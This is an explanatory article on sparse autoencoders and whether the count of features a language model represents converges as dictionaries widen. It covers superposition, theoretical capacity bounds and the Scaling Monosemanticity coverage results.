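# How many features a neural network has, and whether the count converges as dictionaries grow

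## Background: features, dictionaries and the question of the count

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. These parts make up a dictionary. A part might stand for Arabic script, DNA sequences or a particular country. Early dictionaries for language models had hundreds or thousands of entries, recent ones have tens of millions, and the larger dictionaries contain concepts that the smaller ones lack. Nobody has yet shown whether a network represents a definite number of things that a large enough dictionary would list in full, or whether larger dictionaries would keep revealing rarer and rarer ones.

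### Why a network can represent more features than it has dimensions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers called an activation vector, which later layers use. A vector of 512 numbers is a point in a space with 512 dimensions.

A feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, whether or not any dictionary has found it. Most work on SAEs assumes that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. This assumption may not hold for some features. In some models, the days of the week seem to lie around a circle, and a feature that varies over a curve or surface in this way (a feature manifold) has no single direction.

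Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to one another, since a 512-dimensional space, for example, has room for at most 512 such directions. The researchers trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was present only rarely, the network represented all five along overlapping directions.

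Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. Rarity keeps interference low because two rare features seldom occur on the same token. A nonlinear step in the network can then remove the small false readings that remain.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the number of directions nearly at right angles to each other can grow exponentially with the dimension of the space, although near-right angles alone do not guarantee that a network can recover the individual directions from their sum. We therefore cannot tell how many features a layer holds from its dimension alone.

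### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo superposition by rebuilding each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied to a one-layer language model has two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a list $f$ of activation values, and a decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

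$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $f$ belongs to one latent, which is one unit of the dictionary. The latent's row in $W_e$ determines when it fires, and its column in $W_d$ is its direction. The vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. The width of the dictionary is its number of latents, which is normally larger than the dimension of $x$.

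Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a very large set of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The squared length of $x - \hat{x}$ measures the reconstruction error. The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the residual, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The other term, the sparsity penalty, is the total latent activation multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Without it, a wide dictionary could rebuild any vector from large, meaningless mixtures of latents. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the largest latent activations on each token.

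Shi and colleagues describe three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE of width 3 has learned exactly these directions and uses them in both encoder and decoder, with all offsets at zero and $\lambda = 0.1$. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). Multiplying it by the three encoder rows gives 2, −1 and −1, which ReLU turns into 2, 0 and 0. The decoder returns (2, 0), a perfect reconstruction, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

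If feature 2 is also present, at strength 1, the vector becomes (1.5, 0.87). The encoder rows then give 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so only latent 1 fires. Interference cancels the encoder's response to feature 2, which is left in the residual.

A researcher might respond by widening the dictionary to four latents. Give the new latent the direction (0.87, 0.5), which points straight at the troublesome combination, and adjust the encoder so that latent 1 stays silent there. (An encoder row of (4, 0) with offset −6 does this for latent 1; a row of (1.73, 3) with offset −3.46 works for the new latent.)

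| Features present | Width | Latent that fires | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 2 | 3 | latent 1, at 2 | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 at strength 2, 2 at strength 1 | 3 | latent 1, at 1.5 | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 1 at strength 2, 2 at strength 1 | 4 | latent 4, at 1.73 | (1.5, 0.87) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The wider dictionary's fourth latent helps it reach a lower loss, but the network in this example has only three features.

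### Why the number of latents does not measure the number of features

Researchers choose the width before training begins. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on the same layer of 512 neurons. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on one layer of the language model GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. Researchers often choose the width by a rule of thumb. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) set it at four times the dimension and, for most of its dictionaries, used the penalty that brought the number of active latents closest to 50. The average number of latents active on one token is called the dictionary's L0, and it is 1 in the worked example.

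A latent is alive if it fires at least occasionally on a large sample of text, and otherwise it is dead. Even the number of alive latents depends on how often a latent must fire to qualify, and on how well the training went. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 latents, of which 168 never fired on 100 million tokens. Another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million, and almost none of these made sense to a human reader. The researchers suspected that these rare latents were an artefact of training.

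Being alive does not make a latent a feature, either. It may match one feature, part of one, or, like the fourth latent above, several at once. In a dictionary of 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, about 12 million are alive. Shi and colleagues treat both figures as descriptions of a fitted dictionary, not as feature counts. They also repeat a warning from the makers of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, that many latents probably overlap and that finding 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

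One way to check whether a dictionary's latents correspond to features that are really in the network is to train it again from a different seed, the random starting point of a training run. If they do, two runs that differ only in seed should agree. Good reconstruction can't replace this check. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a dictionary's latents are not guaranteed to be reproducible once its performance has settled.

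### Rare features and the long tail

Firing frequency is the share of tokens on which a latent or a feature is active. It varies widely, and how it declines from the common features to the very rare ones matters a great deal for the count. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens Bricken and colleagues used to train their language model. One of their latents, which responds to abbreviations of a single scientific journal's name, fires on 0.02% of tokens. Much rarer features must exist, because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, language models know about people with only a modest public presence, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in fewer than one token in a million.

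A power law is a common way to describe such a decline. Rank the features from most to least frequent, and suppose that the feature at rank $i$ has frequency

$$p_i = \frac{C}{i^{1+\alpha}}$$

where $C$ is the frequency of the most common feature and $\alpha$, the tail exponent, sets how fast frequency falls. With $\alpha = 0$ this is Zipf's law, which takes its name from the linguist George Zipf and fits word counts in many texts fairly well: the item at rank 2 is half as common as the item at rank 1, and the item at rank 10 is a tenth as common. The table assumes that the most common feature is active on one token in ten.

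| Rank of feature | Zipf's law (α = 0) | Steeper decline (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 token in 10 | 1 token in 10 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 316 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 316,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |

A distribution has a long tail when many rare items together make up a substantial share of the total. In a network with a million features that follow Zipf's law, the features below rank 1,000 account for about 48% of all feature occurrences. With α = 0.5, they account for about 2%. A dictionary that stopped at rank 1,000 would then miss very few of the feature occurrences on a typical token, though it would lack nearly all of the features.

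The exponent also affects which features an SAE can learn. Bricken and colleagues trained each dictionary on about 8 billion activation vectors. In a sample of that size, the feature at rank one million would appear around 800 times under Zipf's law and, on average, less than once with α = 0.5. Bricken and colleagues expected a long tail, with each further gain in explained behaviour needing more features than the last. But researchers can measure firing frequency only for latents already in a dictionary, so they have to infer the far end of the real curve.

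### What the count could do as dictionaries widen

Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of a model's features because it would bring researchers much closer to showing that certain behaviours, such as deliberate deception, never arise in the model. The list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

If the count converges, the network has a fixed stock of features, and once a dictionary is wide enough to hold them all, any further latents should be dead or duplicates. Bricken and colleagues conjectured something close to this. They proposed an "idealized set of features" that training would return if width were unlimited, with narrower dictionaries giving a coarser summary of the same set. Leask and colleagues wrote that a finished list would have to be complete, unique (there is no rival version) and atomic (no entry breaks down into smaller ones).

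At least one other method gives a roughly flat count. Shi and colleagues describe a technique that splits a model's weights, instead of its activations, into components. When its developers varied the number of available components on a four-layer language model from half to four times the standard number, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. For comparison, they also trained transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, and the number of alive latents rose with the width. Components of weights are not features, so the result does not carry over directly to feature counts.

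If the count does not converge, each widening should keep adding latents for properties that the narrower dictionary had left in the residual. A finite network presumably cannot hold infinitely many distinguishable features, so the practical prediction is that new ones will keep appearing up to any width that anyone could train. The early evidence leaned this way. As Bricken and colleagues widened the dictionaries for their one-layer model, they found more latents and also rarer ones, and took this as a sign that they had not exhausted the features of even this small network. However, a converging count would also grow until it levelled off, so growth alone cannot decide between the two predictions. The content of the extra latents matters more, because the number of latents can rise even if the dictionary captures no new properties. In feature splitting, for example, several specific latents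 replace one general latent.

There may also be no correct count to converge on. Bricken and colleagues raised this doubt about their own conjecture, because if some features are manifolds, a dictionary can divide the same curve into ten latents or a thousand. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose length grows as the ruler gets shorter. They used a count of "effective features" that weights each latent by its share of total activation, so that 100 equally active latents count as 100, while a dictionary in which one latent accounts for nearly all the activation counts as little more than 1. In a small controlled network, this count levelled off as the dictionary grew if the researchers set a strong enough sparsity penalty (λ), but kept rising if the penalty was weak.

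## Theory: does a network have a definite number of features?

Counting features requires a rule for what counts as one. The broadest rule counts every property that a person can name and some decoder can read from the activations. Another rule, closer to what an SAE does, counts the directions in the most economical sparse description of the activations. A stricter rule counts only the units that the network's later layers use. These rules can give different numbers for the same layer, even in ordinary cases.

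### Three hard cases

Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, describes a model that represents coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. Suppose a layer has one direction for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a blue square as the sum of "blue" and "square", each at strength 1. A decoder can read all six properties. It can also read "blue square" by checking whether the readings for "blue" and "square" add up to more than 1.5. The same method works for the other eight combinations, so the decoder can read at least 15 properties.

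If objects come in three colours and three shapes, a sparse description can use six latents, two of which fire for each object, or nine latents, one for each combination. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly. If "blue" and "square" are unit vectors at right angles, their sum has length 1.41, so the sparsity penalty for a blue square is 2λ with six latents and 1.41λ with nine. A wide enough SAE trained with this penalty would therefore tend towards the nine combinations. Smith regards this as memorising combinations of the six real parts. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the two descriptions would need 200 and 10,000 latents.

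The same problem arises with a single item, such as New York City. Suppose a layer represents the city by adding "large non-capital city" to "in New York state". Both properties can be read from the resulting vector, and so can the property of being New York City. Two directions are enough to rebuild the vector, but if the training text mentions the city constantly, a separate latent for it would lower the average penalty. A small town that the layer represents in the same way might not be mentioned often enough to justify a latent, so the count depends on the text as well as on the network. Later layers may also respond to the city as a unit even if this one does not, because the model has to respond to the combination to produce facts that hold for New York City alone, such as the name of its mayor.

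The days of the week are even harder to count in models that place them around a circle. A decoder can read whether the day is Tuesday, but also whether the point falls within any chosen arc, so the number of readable properties is unlimited. The size of a sparse description depends on how many latents may fire at once. Three directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point on the circle exactly if two latents may fire together. If only one may fire, each point is approximated by the nearest direction, and with $N$ evenly spaced directions the squared error can reach a fraction $\sin^2(\pi/N)$ of the point's squared length. This is 19% for 7 directions and 0.2% for 70.

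| Case | Readable properties | Directions in a sparse description | Units that later layers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours and three shapes | At least 15 | 6 with two active, or 9 with one active | 6 if later layers read colour and shape separately, more if they also single out combinations |
| New York City | 3 | 2, or 3 if the city is common enough | May differ from layer to layer |
| Weekdays on a circle | No limit | 3 with two active; with one active, it depends on the permitted error | 1 if later layers use the angle, 7 if they only tell the days apart |

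### The argument that there is no definite number

The hope of a complete list of features depends on what Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind when writing the essay, calls the strong feature hypothesis. Smith considers it well supported that networks represent many properties as directions. The strong hypothesis adds that the network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions, and that each direction has a single meaning a person can understand in isolation. If all of this were true, a large enough list would describe the model completely.

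The case against a definite number starts from the premise that features can be subdivided. Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is any simpler. Nothing in the concepts themselves determines where to stop dividing, and at the extreme a dictionary could have one latent for every data point. Leask and colleagues also split many existing latents into more general components by training a second SAE on the first SAE's directions.

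A further premise is that a manifold contains infinitely many directions. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a feature with several dimensions can still behave linearly, as long as it adds to other features and scales with intensity. Each point on the manifold then defines a ray from the origin, and each ray acts like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning, such as "Tuesday". He describes the whole manifold as "an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features".

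The remaining premise, that nothing privileges one resolution over another, is the most doubtful. Olah wrote that the rays are not privileged and that counting them as features would give infinitely many, but left open whether some manifolds have a natural set of axes. The answer may also vary between features. Olah's example is midnight on Tuesday. If a model represents it as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of a continuous feature. If the model never uses the points in between, seven separate features, one per day, describe the days equally well.

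If all three premises hold, the number of features depends on the resolution the observer picks. Smith adds that people can overlook features and infer ones that do not exist. For example, a network might contain an internal counter, like the variable that tracks repetitions in a computer program. Such a counter would not match any property of the text, so a search for nameable properties would miss it.

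Conversely, a model can contain knowledge without having a feature for it. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrates it with chess. A network might move knights correctly using a collection of circuits and rules of thumb, none of which represents the rule for how knights move. This weakens Elhage and colleagues' argument that rare features must exist because language models contain information about obscure people, since a fact may not need its own direction.

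In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong", mainly because of a regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, someone still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. This objection applies to the claim that every feature has a human meaning. Smith found it more defensible, though still doubtful, that directions are the network's main internal format whether or not people can interpret them. Counting directions requires only this second claim, so the regress does not rule out a count.

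### Letting the network, or a stated error, fix the count

One reply is that the network's own computation determines how finely its features should be divided. A researcher can remove or alter a direction and check whether later layers respond as expected. This test would exclude many readable properties. Shi and colleagues describe a result in which suitable one-layer networks with random weights make every pairwise combination ("A and B") of their inputs readable, although no later computation uses these combinations. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that a following layer with n neurons takes only n linear readings, so it cannot read an enormous number of features individually.

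Smith agrees that a feature's meaning lies in how the network uses it, but doubts that the network uses it the same way everywhere. Smith found latents in small language models that helped one grammatical circuit track whether a noun was singular or plural. But the examples that activated these latents most strongly across the whole dataset suggested a more specific meaning. Causal tests might therefore settle what counts as a feature for one task without giving a single total for the network.

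Another reply is to accept that the count depends on resolution and to state the resolution. Shi and colleagues count the features that a given class of decoder can recover within a given error. In their smallest example, one dimension holds two on/off features that point in opposite directions, so the activation is 1, −1 or 0. When the features are rare, a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, because it fails only when both are present and cancel out. The best linear decoder explains half the variance of each. If a feature counts only when the decoder explains more than half its variance, the count is 2 with the ReLU decoder and 0 with the linear one.

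The circle of weekdays also has a definite count in this sense. With one latent active at a time, 32 directions are needed to keep the squared error below 1%, and 315 to keep it below 0.01%. To test for convergence, a researcher would have to fix the permitted error first, then see whether the number of useful latents levels off as the dictionary widens.

### A theorem in favour of a definite count

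In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the most ambitious defence of a definite number of features. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ feature directions, drawn from a total of $M$. They also assume that different sparse sums give clearly different vectors, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs with freely varying strengths.

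Under these assumptions, $M$ is a definite number. No other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer than $K$ latents active at once, and one with fewer than $M$ latents must sometimes use at least $2K$. The proof shows that if another dictionary always used fewer than $2K$, each of the $M$ directions could be paired with a different one of its latents, so it would need at least $M$ latents.

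They illustrate this informally with a person who keeps seeing a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would need "sidewalktree" plus "nosidewalk", although the word "tree" would have been enough.

The hard cases fall outside the theorem's assumptions. No object in Smith's example is both red and blue, so some combinations never occur. If colour and shape are also either on or off, nine latents with one active at a time describe the activations exactly. If their strengths could vary freely, a single "blue square" latent could not reconstruct both a strong "blue" with a weak "square" and a weak "blue" with a strong "square", because the two point in different directions.

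The circle fails for a different reason. Equal amounts of its three directions cancel out, which violates the theorem's conditions. Rotating all three by ten degrees also describes the circle equally well. Peng and colleagues respond that ordinary features can trace out a manifold when their activations are correlated, and they found small sets of latents that recovered manifolds of dates and colours. This suggests that a finite set may be enough, but it does not make the set unique.

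The same work also covers dictionaries too narrow to hold every feature. If the sparsity is right, such a dictionary is guaranteed to recover any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all features ranked beyond the dictionary's width. When feature frequencies have a long tail, that combined frequency is large and the guarantee is weak. For a tail exponent of α = 0.5, the number of guaranteed features grows only as the cube root of the width, which is on the order of 100 features for a million latents. Under Zipf's law, the guarantee covers almost no features unless the dictionary has nearly as many latents as there are features. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

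To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a close match in every wider dictionary. This is consistent with a stable core of common features, even though dictionaries that differ only in seed disagree about many latents. But such a core could exist even if the list of rare features never ended, so the result does not show that $M$ can be reached. The researchers did not test the internal layers of a model that generates text.

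### How many features a layer could store

Mathematics can limit the number of features even without an agreed definition of a feature. The overlap of two directions is the inner product of the unit vectors along them, which is 0 when the directions are at right angles and 1 when they coincide.

To find how many directions fit into $d$ dimensions if a little overlap is acceptable, Garg and colleagues use random directions whose entries are all $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. The overlap of two such directions is the average of $d$ coin flips, each worth 1 or −1, and it exceeds a limit $\mu$ with probability at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. Adding this probability over all pairs among $m$ directions gives less than $m^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. A set with every overlap within the limit must therefore exist whenever

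$$m \le e^{d\mu^2/4}.$$

Recovering the features is harder than fitting their directions in. Suppose that at most $k$ features are active at once, each with strength at most 1, and that a linear decoder measures each feature along its own direction. Every other active feature can add an error of up to $\mu$, so the total error stays below $k\mu$. For on/off features, an error below 0.5 is enough to tell present from absent, so $\mu$ can be as large as $0.5/k$. In a layer of width 4,096, the formula then becomes $m \le e^{256/k^2}$.

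| Features active at once | Features guaranteed to be readable at width 4,096 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 2 trillion |
| 4 | 8.9 million |
| 5 | 28,000 |
| 6 or more | 4,096 (directions at right angles do better than random ones) |

The total number of features has much less effect on the required width than the number active at once. With four active, doubling the total from 8.9 million to 17.8 million adds only 177 dimensions to the required width of 4,096. Allowing a fifth active feature, with the total still at 8.9 million, raises the required width to 6,400.

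No linear decoder could do much better. The construction needs a width proportional to $k^2\log m$, and Garg and colleagues prove that every linear decoder needs a width of at least the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$, even if it measures a feature along a different direction from the one that represents it. For on/off features, adding an offset and a ReLU does not improve the rate. The encoder of a standard SAE has this form, so the limit applies to it too.

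A sparse decoder does better because it searches for the list of feature strengths that produces each activation vector with the smallest total. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that a width proportional to $k\log(m/k)$ is enough. The required width therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, $k$, rather than to $k^2$.

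Ignoring constant factors, if a network has a million features ($m$) and 50 are active ($k$), $k\log(m/k)$ is about 500 and $k^2\log m$ is about 35,000. With 100 active, these rise to about 900 and 138,000. With 50 active and a billion features in total, they are only about 800 and 52,000.

These guarantees cover the worst case, in which every active feature pushes the reading the wrong way. Usually the errors partly cancel. Random directions at width 4,096 typically overlap by about 1/64, so 50 active features of strength 1 together add an error of around 0.11. A threshold of 0.5 would then misread only about three in a million absent features as present. A layer that tolerates occasional mistakes can therefore store far more features than the table shows.

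### How many features a layer could compute

Storing a feature only requires that its value be recoverable from the activations. Networks also have to compute new features from existing ones, and *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that this is much more demanding. The paper studies tasks such as computing a chosen list of pairwise combinations of features, or reordering the features so that, for example, input feature 1 becomes output feature 7.

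Their lower bound comes from counting parameter settings. There are $m!$ ways to rearrange $m$ features, and a network that can be set up to perform any of them needs a different parameter setting for each. With $B$ bits of parameters there are $2^B$ settings, so $B$ must be at least $\log_2(m!)$, which grows like $m\log m$. A network with $n$ neurons per layer, a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per parameter has on the order of $n^2$ bits, so it can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. A similar bound holds if the network may fail on a fixed share of the inputs, as long as that share is below half.

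At width 4,096, a single square matrix has 16.8 million parameters. At 16 bits each, that is 268 million bits, enough to specify any rearrangement of about 12 million features. The same width could store 6 × 10²⁷ features with two active at once. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to their bound, and conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network computes.

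That conclusion needs care when applied to a trained model because, as Shi and colleagues stress, the bound limits an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family. A network built for one task can be smaller. For example, a network that always computes every pairwise combination of its inputs can be narrower than the bound for an arbitrary list of the same length, because its parameters do not need to specify which combinations to compute.

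### Why these figures are ceilings

Figures like 12 million or 6 × 10²⁷ describe how many features a layer could hold or compute, and a trained layer could use only a tiny fraction of that capacity. The storage results rely on directions that a mathematician chose for the purpose, and training may never find such an arrangement. The arrangement may also be unnecessary, because training favours a feature only if representing it lowers the loss. This is why the toy network of Elhage and colleagues sometimes dropped features.

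The bounds also take the list of features as given, so they apply equally whether the features are six colours and shapes or their nine combinations. They depend heavily on the number of features active at once, which nobody can observe directly in a trained network. An SAE's L0 is a poor substitute because it depends on the sparsity setting the researcher chose.

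## Observation: which concepts get their own latent in a large model

We can't tell from capacity limits how many features a trained layer actually has. Another approach is to list things a large model clearly knows about and check which of them have their own latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their study is still the main evidence on how rare a concept can be before a dictionary of a given size leaves it out.

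### The three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of three widths on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream is the running total of what the layers have computed for a token so far, and is unrelated to the residual that a dictionary leaves. In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens.

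| Width | Dead latents | Alive latents | One over the number of alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many alive latents. The researchers thought better training methods might reduce the number of dead latents.

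### How the researchers decided that a concept had a latent

To find a latent that represents Richard Feynman, the researchers gave the model the words "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded which latents fired on the last token. They had Claude 3 Sonnet explain what each of the five most strongly activated latents responds to. A human rater then judged whether any of the explanations identified the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the latent. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, but one that mentioned such physicists, "especially" Feynman, barely passed.

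This procedure can miss a latent that ranks sixth, or one whose explanation is vaguer than its behaviour. It can also overcount, because a latent that fires on a concept's name may not fire on most other text about the concept. Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson tested this in a July 2024 note from Anthropic. They had a newer Claude model rate 160,000 text snippets for relevance to four concepts that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had matched to latents. The Golden Gate Bridge came up too rarely to analyse. For the other three (brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions), the matched latents did not fire on most of the snippets where the concept was present, even highly relevant ones.

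Other latents often fired on the snippets that the matched latent missed. One, for example, tended to fire very close to the word "brain". A positive result in the coverage study therefore means that some latent identifies the concept when a prompt ends with its name. Covering the concept in other contexts may take many more latents, so the number of alive latents is a poor guide to the number of concepts covered.

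### The frequency threshold

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and can name tens of streets in many of them. Yet in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They took this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found.

They then ran a more systematic test on four families of concepts: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each family had 100 to 200 members, which varied widely in frequency. They favoured single-word names with few other common meanings. To measure frequency, they searched text resembling the SAEs' training data for each name with a space on either side.

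Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, and elements that were rare or absent did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the rough frequency cut-off was similar in all four families. In each dictionary, a concept's chance of having a latent passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents.

The researchers also multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of alive latents in the dictionary. The three curves roughly coincided when plotted against this rescaled frequency. A concept that comes up once in 3 million tokens has a rescaled frequency of 0.34 in the smallest dictionary, 0.91 in the middle one and 3.9 in the largest. It probably lacks a latent in the first, has about even odds of having one in the second and probably has one in the third. The common curve rises gradually, so a concept's frequency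 does not always determine whether it has a latent.

The exact threshold is uncertain because the text search miscounts mentions. It counts the verb "lead" as the metal, and it misses names right before a comma or full stop, as well as descriptions that never use the name. If it missed half of all mentions in every family, the true threshold would be twice as high, but it would still fall in the same proportion as the dictionaries grew. That proportion is the more informative result. However, it comes from common nouns and place names, and features for sarcasm or coding errors may behave differently.

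Templeton and colleagues speculated that the pattern might be connected to Zipf's law. If a dictionary with N alive latents covers the N most common features, then under Zipf's law (α = 0) the rarest of these has a frequency proportional to 1/N, which is how the threshold behaved. With α = 0.5, the threshold would have fallen about 39-fold between the smallest dictionary and the largest, instead of about 11-fold. If this explanation is right, the overlapping curves are indirect evidence for a long tail of features.

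That reading has at least two problems. Feature splitting takes up some of the latents in a larger dictionary (a San Francisco latent in the smallest becomes eleven in the largest), so not all N go to new features. The amount of training text could also produce the pattern. The researchers set the length of the largest training run with a scaling law in which the best width and the best amount of data rise together. If the smaller dictionaries saw less text, the larger ones' extra text alone could have lowered the threshold.

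### What a once-in-a-billion concept would need

If the threshold frequency is about 1/N, a concept with frequency p needs a dictionary with about 1/p alive latents. Templeton and colleagues concluded that a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens should need on the order of a billion alive latents to get its own. That is 85 times as many as their largest dictionary had. If only 35% of latents were alive, as in that dictionary, the width would have to be about 2.9 billion, and the concept would still have only about even odds of getting its own latent. The estimate also extrapolates from a pattern seen over an 11-fold range of alive latents to 85 times the top of that range.

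At this scale, the definition of "alive" can misclassify rare latents. A latent that fires once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of staying silent throughout a 10-million-token sample and being counted as dead. The real error in the largest dictionary is probably smaller, because latents usually fire on more than a concept's name. But a latent that fires only once in a billion tokens would be counted as dead 99% of the time. Researchers would need to run a dictionary on several billion tokens to confirm that it had a billion alive latents.

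The researchers also considered how much training data an SAE needs. If learning a feature takes some fixed number of examples, the text needed to learn N features should grow in proportion to N. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a dictionary of 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens, for the language model GPT-4. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would appear about 40 times in that text. At the same ratio of tokens to latents, a dictionary of a billion latents would need 2.5 trillion tokens.

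Unlike this estimate, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) distinguishes the number of unique activations from the total number used to train the SAE, counting repeats. It also models the combined effect of activation diversity and dictionary width. The distinction between unique and total activations could matter most for rare features, since repeating the same few passages doesn't provide new contexts for them.

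Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features and did not know how they would recognise a complete set. They thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short".

### The "dark matter" argument

In the same July 2024 collection from Anthropic, Chris Olah argued that most of a network's features might be too rare for any practical dictionary to find. He compares them to dark matter, which astronomers cannot observe directly but can detect through its effects.

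Olah starts from a dictionary of Claude's features, whose size he gives as 13 million. Some of its latents represent San Francisco neighbourhoods. Claude can also answer questions about small coffee shops in the city and about which streets cross. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks. This suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or 1.3 billion, "and probably more", with the additional ones correspondingly rarer in the text.

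As another hint, Olah notes that Claude knows who he is, although the dictionaries were nowhere near having a latent for him. He also suggests that networks may have features that only reproduce particular memorised text, and that these could be both extremely numerous and extremely rare. Together, such features could be the vast majority, though they would matter less because they are so seldom active. Olah leaves open whether someone might find a method efficient enough to reach them.

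The note's argument depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the hundred-to-one ratio applies across the whole dictionary. That is reasonable for neighbourhoods, but the dictionaries also contain latents for code syntax and list positions, which have no obvious equivalent of a hundred coffee shops. If only one latent in ten stood for something with a hundred missing parts, the total would grow about 11-fold instead of 100-fold.

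Other rough estimates are lower than 1.3 billion. Claude 3 Sonnet's size is not public, so readers discussing the LessWrong post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* assumed that it resembled a model with 70 billion parameters. One reader drew on theoretical work in which capacity grows roughly with the square of the residual stream's width. Squaring a width of about 8,200 gave 67 million features. Another reader assumed that the model memorises 6 billion bits of information and uses 12 bits per feature, which gives 500 million features. Both figures are guesses, and the second reader doubted that SAEs would work with features that sparse.

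The other assumption is that each shop or street has a feature of its own.

### Whether knowing something requires a feature for it

A dictionary may still contain the information about a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that the model can represent a concept through several related features at once, as in the New York City example. It might similarly represent a London borough that has no latent of its own by combining "district of London" with features for the borough's location and character.

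Street intersections are the weakest of Olah's examples because a model does not need a separate feature for each one to answer questions about where streets meet. A hundred streets form 4,950 pairs, but a model with one feature per street can represent any crossing by activating the features for its two streets.

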